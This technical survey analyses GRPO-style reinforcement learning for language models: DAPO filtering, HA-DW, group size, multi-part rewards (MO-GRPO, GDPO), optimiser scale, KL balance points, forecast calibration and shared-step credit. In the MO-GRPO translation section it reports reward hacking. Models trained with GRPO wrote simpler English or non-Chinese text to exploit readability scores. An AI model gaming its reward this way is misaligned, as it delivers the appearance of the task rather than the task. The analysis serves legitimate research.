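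The same reasoning applies to losses that divide by σ, so DAPO's filter leaves the weights from σ unchanged. The multiplier is the reciprocal of the share of candidate groups that are mixed, so it grows during training as the model masters its prompts. Mastered prompts would otherwise shrink the average update, and the filter counteracts this.

Sampling the same prompt again until its group is mixed is a different rule. Every prompt then gets one place in the batch, however rarely it produces a mixed group, and its weight is multiplied by

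1 / (1 − p^G − (1−p)^G)

With groups of eight, the multiplier is 1.76 at a pass rate of p = 0.1 and 12.9 at p = 0.01. It is also the average number of groups the model must generate for the prompt to get one that isn't discarded. Because the multiplier depends on the pass rate, the rule changes the objective. The multiplier is the same at p and 1 − p, so very easy prompts gain as much weight as very hard ones. If the loss also divides by σ, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets 3.9 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5, compared with 1.33 times under ordinary GRPO.

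The two rules are easy to confuse. The simulation by Bay and Yearick includes a method labelled DAPO that resamples unanimous groups. It was the fastest of their three methods at improving performance on the hardest quarter of prompts, but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The extra samples were concentrated on very easy and very hard prompts, which suggests that the method resampled the same prompts. If so, some of its speed came from giving hard prompts extra weight, which DAPO's own rule doesn't do.

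### HA-DW and its results

To correct the conditional bias, Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches and compares each group mean m with it. Their formulas reduce to two multipliers:

correct response: λ × e^(C−m)

wrong response: λ × e^(m−C)

With C = 0.5, a group with one correct response in eight has m = 0.125. HA-DW multiplies the correct response's advantage by 1.45λ and the wrong responses' advantages by 0.69λ. In a group with seven correct responses, the multipliers are swapped, so the single wrong response gets a larger penalty.

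Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO and trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems with groups of eight. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks (MATH500, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, Minerva and OlympiadBench), without and then with HA-DW.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 53.4 |
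| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 24.9 → 25.8 | 26.5 → 28.1 |

On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the average gains were 1.6 to 3.4 points. The improvement over GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model persisted across five independent runs, and was 1.5 points when both methods had the same budget of 120 million generated tokens. These checks make it unlikely that the gains are due to chance or simply to longer responses.

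### Less bias or more weight on hard prompts?

The gains don't show that the conditional bias was harming training, because every run, including those labelled DAPO, had filtering switched off. Unanimous groups therefore stayed in the batch and contributed zero. When these groups are kept, the error cancels exactly if the loss doesn't divide by σ.

If C stays fixed, HA-DW's multipliers depend only on whether a response is correct and how many other responses in its group are correct. By Davis and Recht's result, such a rule can only change the weights of prompts. The table gives those weights for groups of eight without σ, relative to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5.

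| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True advantages in mixed groups, zero in unanimous ones | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| HA-DW with C = 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| HA-DW with C = 0.7 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Removing the conditional bias completely would barely change the weights, and would put hard prompts at a slight disadvantage. HA-DW instead gives hard prompts 28% to 50% more weight than medium ones. Yang and colleagues say HA-DW reduces the exploitation of easy prompts, but it doesn't reduce the total weight of easy prompts in these examples, because it increases the penalty on their rare wrong responses.

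Group size also helps separate the explanations. Doubling G from 8 to 16 reduces the conditional error at p = 0.1 by about 70%, from 0.076 to 0.023. If this error were what held GRPO back, groups of 16 should have produced most of HA-DW's benefit. When Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, the larger groups raised average accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.0%, while HA-DW with groups of eight reached 48.7%. They present this as evidence that HA-DW is more efficient than larger groups, but it is also evidence against their explanation of why HA-DW works.

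The constant λ also accounts for part of the gain. HA-DW scored 47.4% with λ = 1 and reached the full 48.7% only with λ = 1.3. Since λ multiplies every advantage by the same number, it can't correct an error that differs between prompts. It may help by changing the size of the updates, or the best value may partly reflect tuning on the benchmarks. A run of plain GRPO with all advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to difficulty.

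The remaining evidence is consistent with the gain coming from extra weight on hard prompts. Applying HA-DW to hard prompts alone gave 48.2%, which is most of the gain, and the full method improved accuracy on the hard MATH500 problems by 3.4% while leaving accuracy on the easier ones about level. When Yang and colleagues reversed some rewards on hard prompts, HA-DW's advantage over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6. Putting more weight on hard prompts makes the checker's mistakes on those prompts more harmful. HA-DW looks like a useful choice of objective for these models, justified in the same way as the transforms in the previous section.

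### Choosing a group size

If a loss doesn't divide by σ or length, even groups of two give an expected update in the right direction, at half the size. The case for larger groups then rests on noise. But with a fixed number N of responses per step, a larger group also means fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the gradient for the leave-one-out method is

c₁G/N + c₂/N + c₃/(N(G−1))

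Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, while c₂ and c₃ measure variation between responses to the same prompt. Larger groups increase the c₁ term, because the batch covers fewer prompts, and reduce the c₃ term, because the baseline becomes more accurate. The sum is smallest at

G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

If c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best group size is eight. The part of the error that depends on group size would be 36% higher with groups of four and 28% higher with groups of 16.

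Gong and colleagues measured the error on GSM8K and three synthetic tasks, and found that the best group size varied between tasks and during training. Their method therefore re-estimates the ratio c₃/c₁ from a pilot sample about every 50 steps. The estimate becomes unstable when c₁ is close to zero, so the method penalises group sizes whose predicted error is uncertain. Gong and colleagues report better results than with fixed group sizes, with modest extra computation. If the loss included division by σ, changing the group size during a run would also change the implied objective.

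Bay and Yearick propose a different rule, based on how large a group must be for GRPO's expected update to reach a given fraction of its large-group value. To reach 95%, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 needs 11 responses, one with 0.1 needs 36, and one with 0.05 needs 69. These sizes are useful to a developer who wants the arcsine objective, but they aren't minimums for accurate training, since a smaller group brings GRPO closer to optimizing the plain pass rate.

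Larger groups can't remove every source of noise. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models for long conversations with a reward at each turn. Two conversations may have reached very different situations by the same turn, but a group mean gives both the same baseline. This adds variance at any group size, which is one reason they chose PPO with its trained critic.

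## Reward scale and rewards with several parts

With graded rewards, σ can fall below the minimum that right-or-wrong rewards give it in a mixed group. If a group's two responses get rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, dividing by σ gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. The division therefore erases the scale of the rewards within each prompt. AdamW also nearly erases the overall scale of the rewards in a run.

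### A small bonus at full strength

Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a short response earns a bonus of 0.1. In a group of four responses, all are wrong and two are short. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the mean and σ are both 0.05. The short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. If two of the four had been correct and none had been short, the advantages would also have been +1 and −1. Without dividing by σ, the advantages would be ±0.05 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second.

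Hard prompts produce many groups like this. If the model has a pass rate of 0.1 and half its responses are short, whether or not they are correct, 57% of its groups of four contain only wrong answers that differ in brevity. Suppose one logit controls correctness and another controls brevity. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the expected push towards correctness is 3.6 times the push towards brevity. With the division, the push towards brevity is 1.8 times as large as the push towards correctness, even though the brevity bonus is only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

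Discarding unanimous groups helps only if the filter is based on correctness. A filter based on total reward keeps these groups, because the rewards within each group differ.

Some designers discard the scale of rewards on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that replaces rewards with their ranks. The argument for it is that reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy. Ranking is reasonable for a single reward model whose scores have no natural unit, but it gives a near-tie as much influence as a clear win. It doesn't suit the brevity bonus, because the designer chose the value of 0.1 deliberately.

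### Why the part with the largest spread dominates

When a reward is the sum of several parts, the advantage is the sum of the centred parts, divided by one common σ. If the parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between part i and the advantage is

σᵢ² / (σᵢ × σ) = σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of part i. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove this for large groups and illustrate it with two parts whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. Here σ is √26 ≈ 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the advantage almost ignores the part with the smaller spread.

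Removing σ doesn't help, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number leaves these correlations unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues prove the same formula for Dr. GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also notes that σ preserves the relative weights of the parts within a group. In its example, one part with a large scale accounts for about 91% of the variance used to compute σ, so it largely determines the size of all the advantages.

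A designer who adds parts with very different spreads has therefore written a reward that favors the parts with larger spreads, and an unbiased loss would optimize that reward as written. The hidden preference arises between groups, because dividing by σ magnifies the groups in which only the part with the small spread varies, as the brevity example shows.

A large spread can also be pure noise. Ichihara and colleagues trained a small network to choose among 50 options, each scored by three noisy rewards. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. With groups of eight and five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. They had trouble finding the best option because the noisiest reward drowned out the most precise one. They weren't sacrificing one goal for another, since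 the same option was best on average for all three rewards.

### MO-GRPO and readable translations

MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each part within the group before adding them up:

Aᵢ = Σₖ ( Rₖ(oᵢ) − mean(Rₖ) ) / σₖ

With K uncorrelated reward parts, each part's correlation with the advantage is 1/√K, or 0.71 for two parts. Multiplying one part by a positive constant doesn't change the advantage, so the designer doesn't have to put the parts on a common scale.

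The main test was English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards. BLEURT, a learned metric, scored the accuracy of the translation, and jReadability scored how easy the Japanese was to read. The Llama model's readability scores varied about 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as its BLEURT scores, depending on the type of text. Each cell in the table gives the BLEURT score, the readability score and the trained model's win rate against the base model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

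| Method | Sarashina 2.2, 3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.66, 0.70, 50.0% | 0.67, 0.66, 50.0% | 0.65, 0.67, 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.67, 0.73, 68.4% | 0.67, 0.66, 69.6% | 0.63, 0.77, 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy on all three models. In one example, the Llama model rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

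This is reward hacking, since the readability scores for Chinese and Japanese didn't check which language the output was in. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output that wasn't in Chinese, the share of such output fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%, so repairing the reward removed most of the difference between the methods.

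In another control, Ichihara and colleagues gave each reward a fixed scale throughout training, using a mean and standard deviation measured once on an older dataset. The model didn't exploit the readability score, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. They conclude that a sensible scale matters more than normalising within each group. A fixed scale also keeps the objective the same for every prompt. However, the spread of each reward differs between kinds of text, which they expect to make training less stable.

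Normalising each part can also almost stop learning when the parts conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with a reward model that favours long answers and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. With MO-GRPO, the Llama model's reward-model score rose only from 5.26 to 5.28 and its length score stayed at 0.42, while with GRPO the scores moved to 5.56 and 0.37. For two parts with correlation r, each part's correlation with MO-GRPO's advantage is √((1+r)/2), which falls to 0.32 when r is −0.8. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying close to the base model the right outcome here. A designer who cared more about quality than length would disagree, and MO-GRPO as tested has no weights to express that preference.

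### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, addresses a different problem. Suppose a task has two right-or-wrong rewards and a group has two responses. Whether the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, dividing by σ gives the same pair of advantages, so a response that satisfies both requirements gets no larger an advantage than one that satisfies only one. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, as MO-GRPO does, so the gap between 0 and 2 counts twice as much as the gap between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each normalised reward by a weight, adds them, and normalises the sum over the whole batch.

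The paper supports GDPO by counting how many different advantage values it can produce, but a higher count isn't better in itself. Three responses that each satisfy exactly one of two equally important requirements should get the same advantage, and under GRPO they do. They also do under GDPO with equal weights, because the two normalised parts of the reward are exact opposites and cancel, although the paper claims that GDPO would separate them.

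The experiments are more persuasive. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by σ, the model never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the scales of the rewards suggest another reason. The correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward, so it dominates their plain sum. Dividing by σ enlarges the advantages in groups whose responses are equally correct but differ in format, and the model can learn the format from those groups. The same effect gives a trivial brevity bonus too much weight,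 but here it may have helped the model learn a requirement that mattered.

Another experiment compared GRPO and GDPO by training three models on competition mathematics, with a second reward for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Both methods reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. On the AIME 2024 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Its share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. GDPO thus shortened this model's responses with almost no loss of accuracy, but the two larger models lost 2.3 and 6.8 percentage points even with GDPO.

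Lowering the weight of the length reward had little effect until it fell to a quarter of the weight on correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% with GDPO, compared with 53.1% with the ordinary length reward and 55.4% before training. With GRPO, its score rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. More responses exceeded the length limit (12.3% with GDPO and 29.2% with GRPO), so part of the gain may come from the extra room to reason.

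On programming problems with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 3 percentage points over GRPO, and responses were of similar length. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer responses over the length limit.

### What separate normalisation does to the weights

Normalising each part creates a hidden objective of its own. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that, if the standard deviations count as constants, GDPO climbs

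E [ Σₖ ( wₖ / σₖ(q) ) × E[Rₖ] ]

where wₖ is the chosen weight of part k and σₖ(q) is its standard deviation on prompt q. A part gets more weight on the prompts where it varies least.

Suppose eight of 16 responses are correct and one is too long. With separate normalisation, the long response loses 3.9 and a wrong response loses 1. In the plain sum, they lose 0.94 and 0.5, so separate normalisation doubles the relative penalty for length. This may be why GDPO kept more responses within the limit. Olaleye and colleagues point out that with groups of four, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong part of the reward is either zero or nearly constant, so the reweighting matters mainly for graded parts.

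The table compares the expected pushes in groups of four, using the earlier prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 and the brevity bonus of 0.1.

| Rule | Push towards correctness, relative to brevity |
|---|---|
| Sum, without division | 3.6 |
| Sum, divided by σ (GRPO) | 0.55 |
| Each part normalised, equal weights (MO-GRPO) | 0.38 |
| Each part normalised, weights of 1 and 0.1 (GDPO) | 3.8 |

MO-GRPO removes the scale of each reward, including the designer's factor of 0.1. GDPO comes close to the undivided sum because it applies the weights after normalising. TRL, a widely used training library, can normalise before or after applying the weights, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows how to select the first option. Switching the order without changing the weights changes the training objective.

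GDPO's final step, normalising over the batch, multiplies all the advantages by the same number. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, GDPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number of groups whose rewards are not all the same. If M is a quarter of B, every advantage doubles.

When parts of the reward are correlated, their sum counts what they share more than once. Olaleye and colleagues remove the correlation before adding the parts. In seven paired tool-calling runs with three rewards, this raised the average training reward by 3.8% over GDPO, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. The correction can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two parts weighted 1 and 0.3, this happens once their correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the correlation was about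 0.98, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Correlation needs no correction if the weights refer to the original rewards, as designers usually intend.

### Multiplying all the rewards

AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times

m / ( √v + ε )

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, by an amount that doesn't depend on the gradient.

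Fontana and colleagues work out what happens when a designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant φ and the advantages are only centred. The advantages grow by a factor of φ, and without a KL penalty so does the gradient. Then m grows by φ and v by φ², so the update becomes

φm / ( φ√v + ε ) = m / ( √v + ε/φ )

If ε is negligible, φ disappears. Paying 10 for a correct answer instead of 1 trains the same model.

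Whether ε is negligible depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose a parameter has a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶. With PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸, the update is 99.0% of the learning rate, and multiplying the rewards by ten raises it to 99.9%. Some reinforcement-learning code uses an ε of 10⁻⁵. The update is then 9% of the learning rate, and multiplying the rewards by ten raises it to 50%. Fontana and colleagues note that papers often leave ε out of their lists of settings, so readers can't always tell which case applies.

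The result applies to a factor that multiplies the whole gradient throughout the run. AdamW doesn't restore the balance between prompts, or between correctness and brevity, because it receives only their combined gradient. Late in training, it can also magnify a small part of the reward. Once the responses within nearly all groups have the same correctness reward, the remaining gradient comes from the brevity bonus. As the earlier, larger gradients fade from v, the steps return towards their old size, and a tiny bonus can cause updates as large as correctness once did. This can happen even if the loss doesn't divide by σ.

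A KL penalty breaks the invariance, as in the earlier example of doubled rewards:

φR − βD = φ × ( R − (β/φ) D )

AdamW cancels the φ outside the brackets, so the run is equivalent to one with the original rewards and a penalty coefficient of β/φ. With β = 0.04, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as lowering β to 0.004.

Dividing by σ also changes the strength of the penalty. The reward term becomes R/σ, so the effective penalty on a prompt is βσ, and removing σ strengthens the penalty wherever σ is below 1. This could explain why removing σ had different effects in the Japanese and Chinese translation experiments. Ichihara and colleagues used a version of Dr. GRPO that removed only σ and kept the length divisor, with a β of 0.04 in all runs. In Japanese, where the readability scores had a spread of about 0.2, removing σ made the models exploit readability much less. In Chinese,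 where the spread was about 1 or more in most kinds of text, the Llama model exploited it just as much without σ. Removing σ would have made the penalty roughly five times as strong in Japanese and hardly changed it in Chinese. A Japanese run that kept σ and used a larger β would test this explanation.

### Where GRPO settles under a KL penalty

With a penalty, training can reach a balance in which the pull of the reward equals the pull of the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, calculate where this balance lies. They ignore clipping and assume that the model can adjust its probabilities separately for each prompt. At the balance point, every response that keeps some probability satisfies

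π(o) = π_ref(o) / ( 1 − x/β )

where x is the expected advantage of o minus the average over the model's own responses.

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback instead multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward. The difference matters most for bad responses. With β = 0.04, a response whose expected advantage is 1 below average keeps about 1/26 of its reference probability under GRPO. Under the exponential rule, the same shortfall in reward would multiply its probability by e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹, relative to an average response.

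The milder formula comes from the KL term. *DeepSeekMath* uses this term to estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref), but when the training code samples from the current model and treats those samples as fixed, the term's gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). That divergence becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a response that the reference model could give. Vojnovic and Yun show that multiplying the term by the importance ratio, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* does, corrects the gradient and restores the exponential rule.

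The effect of σ at this balance point is clearest in groups of two. Each reward lies half the gap between them away from their mean, and σ is also half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. GRPO then uses only which response won. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives the better one 10% of the time. By Vojnovic and Yun's formula with β = 0.04, the probability of the better answer settles at 96.4% if it always wins, and at 82.4% if a noisy judge prefers it only 60% of the time.

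In very large groups, the formula with σ depends on which answer has the higher reward but not on how much higher it is. Applying the same condition to advantages without σ gives the last column of the table.

| Reward gap between the two answers | Probability of the better answer, with σ | Probability of the better answer, without σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 12.8% |

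If a model can't solve a prompt and its answers differ in reward only by the brevity bonus of 0.1, GRPO trains it to give the short answer almost every time. Without the division by σ, the KL penalty would limit the short answer to about two thirds of responses. The division therefore affects the final model as well as the speed of training, and a small β does little to prevent this.

Vojnovic and Yun report no experiments. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tests a related calculation for rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a diversity bonus. With groups of four, dividing by σ moves the predicted balance point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. This result supports the general method of predicting where training will settle, but not the formulas for the KL penalty.

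### Overconfident forecasts

Dividing by σ can change which responses to a prompt the update favours when a model forecasts uncertain events, but not when its answers are simply right or wrong. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the outcome that occurred. This reward is highest on average for an honest forecast.

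Suppose the event has a true probability of 0.8, and the model gives forecasts of 0.75 and 0.85 equally often. Take a group with one of each. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores 0.063 above the group mean. If it doesn't happen, the higher forecast scores 0.255 below the mean. The average over both outcomes is

0.8 × 0.063 − 0.2 × 0.255 ≈ −0.001

so the update hardly favours either forecast. After division by σ, however, the higher forecast gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't:

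0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6

The division removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong. A forecast of 0.95 would also beat one of 0.85, so training keeps pushing forecasts upwards. In groups of two, this happens whenever the event is more likely than not, with any scoring rule that gives higher forecasts a better score when the event happens.

Bereket and Leskovec give an approximation for larger groups. GRPO divides the scores by their spread, which depends on whether the event happens. When forecasts are above one half, scores vary more if the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward. The difference grows as forecasts become more confident.

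In their simulation, questions came from 20 categories with different true probabilities, and forecasts could range from 0.01 to 0.99. GRPO drove the forecast to 0.99 in every category with a true probability above one half and to 0.01 in every category below it. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real biological data to predict whether switching off a given gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

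| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without σ | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing σ cut the error on the gene data by almost 90%. Accuracy, which measures only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%, hardly changed, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Clipping didn't cause the problem, since the simulated results were nearly the same with one update per round as with ten, even under a very tight clipping limit.

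The evidence against dividing by σ is stronger here than in any of the mathematics experiments. The comparison changes only this division, the effect is large, and the formula predicts its direction. The comparison covers one language model and one biological dataset, but the calculation for groups of two doesn't depend on either. Centring rewards without dividing by σ is the safer choice for training on uncertain outcomes.

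## Which tokens and which correct answers are reinforced

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, but responses to the same prompt often overlap. If a correct response and an incorrect one begin with the same tokens, training on the correct response raises the probability of those tokens and training on the incorrect one lowers it. The token weights in the loss determine which effect is stronger.

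### Openings that several responses share

If two responses have the same first tokens, they also have the same ∇log π for each of those tokens, since both the token and its context are identical. Fontana and colleagues add up the contributions and find that the update on a shared opening is

( Σᵢ ωᵢ Aᵢ ) × ∇log π(opening)

where the sum runs over the responses that contain the opening, and ωᵢ is the token weight times the importance ratio. If every response in the group shares the opening and all the weights are equal, the sum is zero, because a group's advantages always add up to zero. This is the right result, since an opening common to all the responses can't explain why only some of them were correct.

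Suppose four responses share an opening. Two are correct and have 100 tokens, and two are wrong and have 400. Without division by σ, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Equal token weights give the opening a net push of zero, but with the length divisor the push is

2 × 0.5/100 − 2 × 0.5/400 = +0.0075

before the division by group size. If the correct responses were the long ones, the push would be −0.0075. Dr. GRPO and DAPO give every token in a group the same weight at the first update, so they avoid this effect.

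Fontana and colleagues connect the result to the length bias, and a short calculation suggests that the two are the same thing. Suppose a model begins with either opening A or opening B, and one logit controls the choice. The expected update of that logit is proportional to

π(A) × π(B) × (Q_A − Q_B)

where Q_A and Q_B are the average implied rewards, (R − p)/|o|, of the responses that begin with A and B. If both openings lead to the same mix of lengths and results, the expected update is zero. Groups that all begin with A may push A up by 0.0075, but groups that all begin with B push B up in the same way, so the pushes cancel on average and only add noise. Opening A gains systematically only if its responses have a higher implied reward, for example because its correct responses are shorter.

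The length bias therefore acts on the shared opening, possibly with important effects, since the first few words can commit a model to a terse or rambling style. Fontana and colleagues support this result only with algebra. The empirical validation they mention concerns a separate claim about the optimiser.

### GRPO as an implicit process reward model

When only some responses share an opening, their advantages may not cancel, even with equal weights. Suppose four responses in a group of eight are correct, and those four and one incorrect response begin by drawing a diagram. The mean reward of these five is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the whole group. With σ = 0.5, the advantages applied to the shared opening sum to 5 × (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = +3, an average of +0.6 per response.

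Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove a formal version of this observation. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished response. Sullivan and Koller define a step as a stretch of tokens shared by the same set of responses, and its score as the mean final reward of those responses. They prove that the loss stays the same if each token's advantage is replaced with its step's score minus the group mean, all divided by σ. Responses that share a step have identical tokens, contexts and importance ratios within it, so the loss depends only on the sum of their advantages, and replacing each advantage with their mean leaves that sum unchanged.

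The proof assumes DAPO's token averaging and one update per round of sampling. With GRPO's division by response length, a step's score would be a weighted average that counts short responses more.

Sullivan and Koller measured how often responses overlap while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics problems. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses contained a shared opening, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. Two responses that start with the same word are enough to count, so the share of each response that overlapped with another is more informative. That share rose sharply as accuracy on the validation problems levelled off.

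*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) argues instead that GRPO gives uniform credit to whole responses and is poorly suited to learning which step matters. The two accounts are compatible because GRPO scores a step only where responses overlap, and that score may be based on just two or three continuations. Once a response has diverged from all the others in its group, its remaining tokens get the same advantage whether their reasoning is good or bad.

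### The proposed flaw in shared steps

Sullivan and Koller argue that these implicit step scores are flawed because GRPO multiplies each score by the number of responses that share the step. In their example, six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The mean reward is 0.33 for those three and 0.42 for all six, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22 (using the sample standard deviation). GRPO then makes the opening of the best response less likely, and the update is three times as large because three responses share that opening. Updates for openings with positive scores are multiplied in the same way, which they say discourages the model from exploring alternatives.

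Sullivan and Koller's fix, λ-GRPO, divides the loss at each token by the number of responses that share the token's step. This removes the multiplication, but the loss still pushes down the probability of the best response's opening. They acknowledge that the fix only lessens this second problem.

By the test for a hidden objective, however, multiplying by an opening's probability is correct. An opening that the model gives 30% of the time should appear in about 30% of the sampled responses, so summing over those responses weights the opening by its probability. Suppose again that one logit controls the choice between two openings. For a given difference in pass rate, the policy gradient is proportional to the product of their probabilities, which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.09 for a 90/10 choice. In a large group, the λ-GRPO update is instead proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities,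 which is 0.50 for the even choice and 0.82 for the 90/10 choice. λ-GRPO therefore adds a preference for choices where one option is rare, which the stated objective doesn't contain.

That preference may still be useful. Sullivan and Koller first tested λ-GRPO on GPT-2-small, which had to choose left or right four times. One path earned 1, the other paths that began with the same one or two choices earned a negative reward, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. λ-GRPO found the best path more often than GRPO in all six settings. At the end of training in the most extreme setting, λ-GRPO took the best path 75% of the time and GRPO never took it. The exact policy gradient would also have had trouble in that setting. A model choosing at random earns an average of −0.75 after the correct first choice and 0.7 after the other one, so the gradient at first leads away from the best path.

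They also trained two language models with each method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | KL penalty β | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

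λ-GRPO also reached a higher peak on the validation problems in less than half as many steps on average. The Qwen gains are large, but the reported uncertainty for that model on AIME 2024 alone is about nine percentage points, and both models are small. The results make λ-GRPO worth trying as an exploration method, but they don't show that GRPO's step scores are wrong.

### Why likely correct answers gain most

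A right-or-wrong reward gives all correct answers the same score, but a gradient step reinforces some more than others. If each response has its own logit, the gradient of the pass rate p with respect to the logit of a correct response o is π(o) × (1 − p), where π(o) is the response's probability. A correct response with probability 0.3 therefore gets three times the logit increase of one with probability 0.1.

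The table follows two such responses and a wrong one through training with small, exact policy-gradient steps.

| Pass rate | Likelier correct response | Rarer correct response | Likelier response's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 96% |

The rarer correct response gains probability at first, while the wrong response is losing a lot of it. The rarer one then loses probability to the likelier correct response.

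*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* derives the same pattern for GRPO and adds the effects of sampling. Even if the correct answers start out equally likely, a sampled group usually contains more of one than another, and training then amplifies the difference. In the paper's toy simulations, the model settled on one correct answer arbitrarily. Training can also miss a rare correct answer entirely, because an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight, and a run may visit each prompt only a few times.

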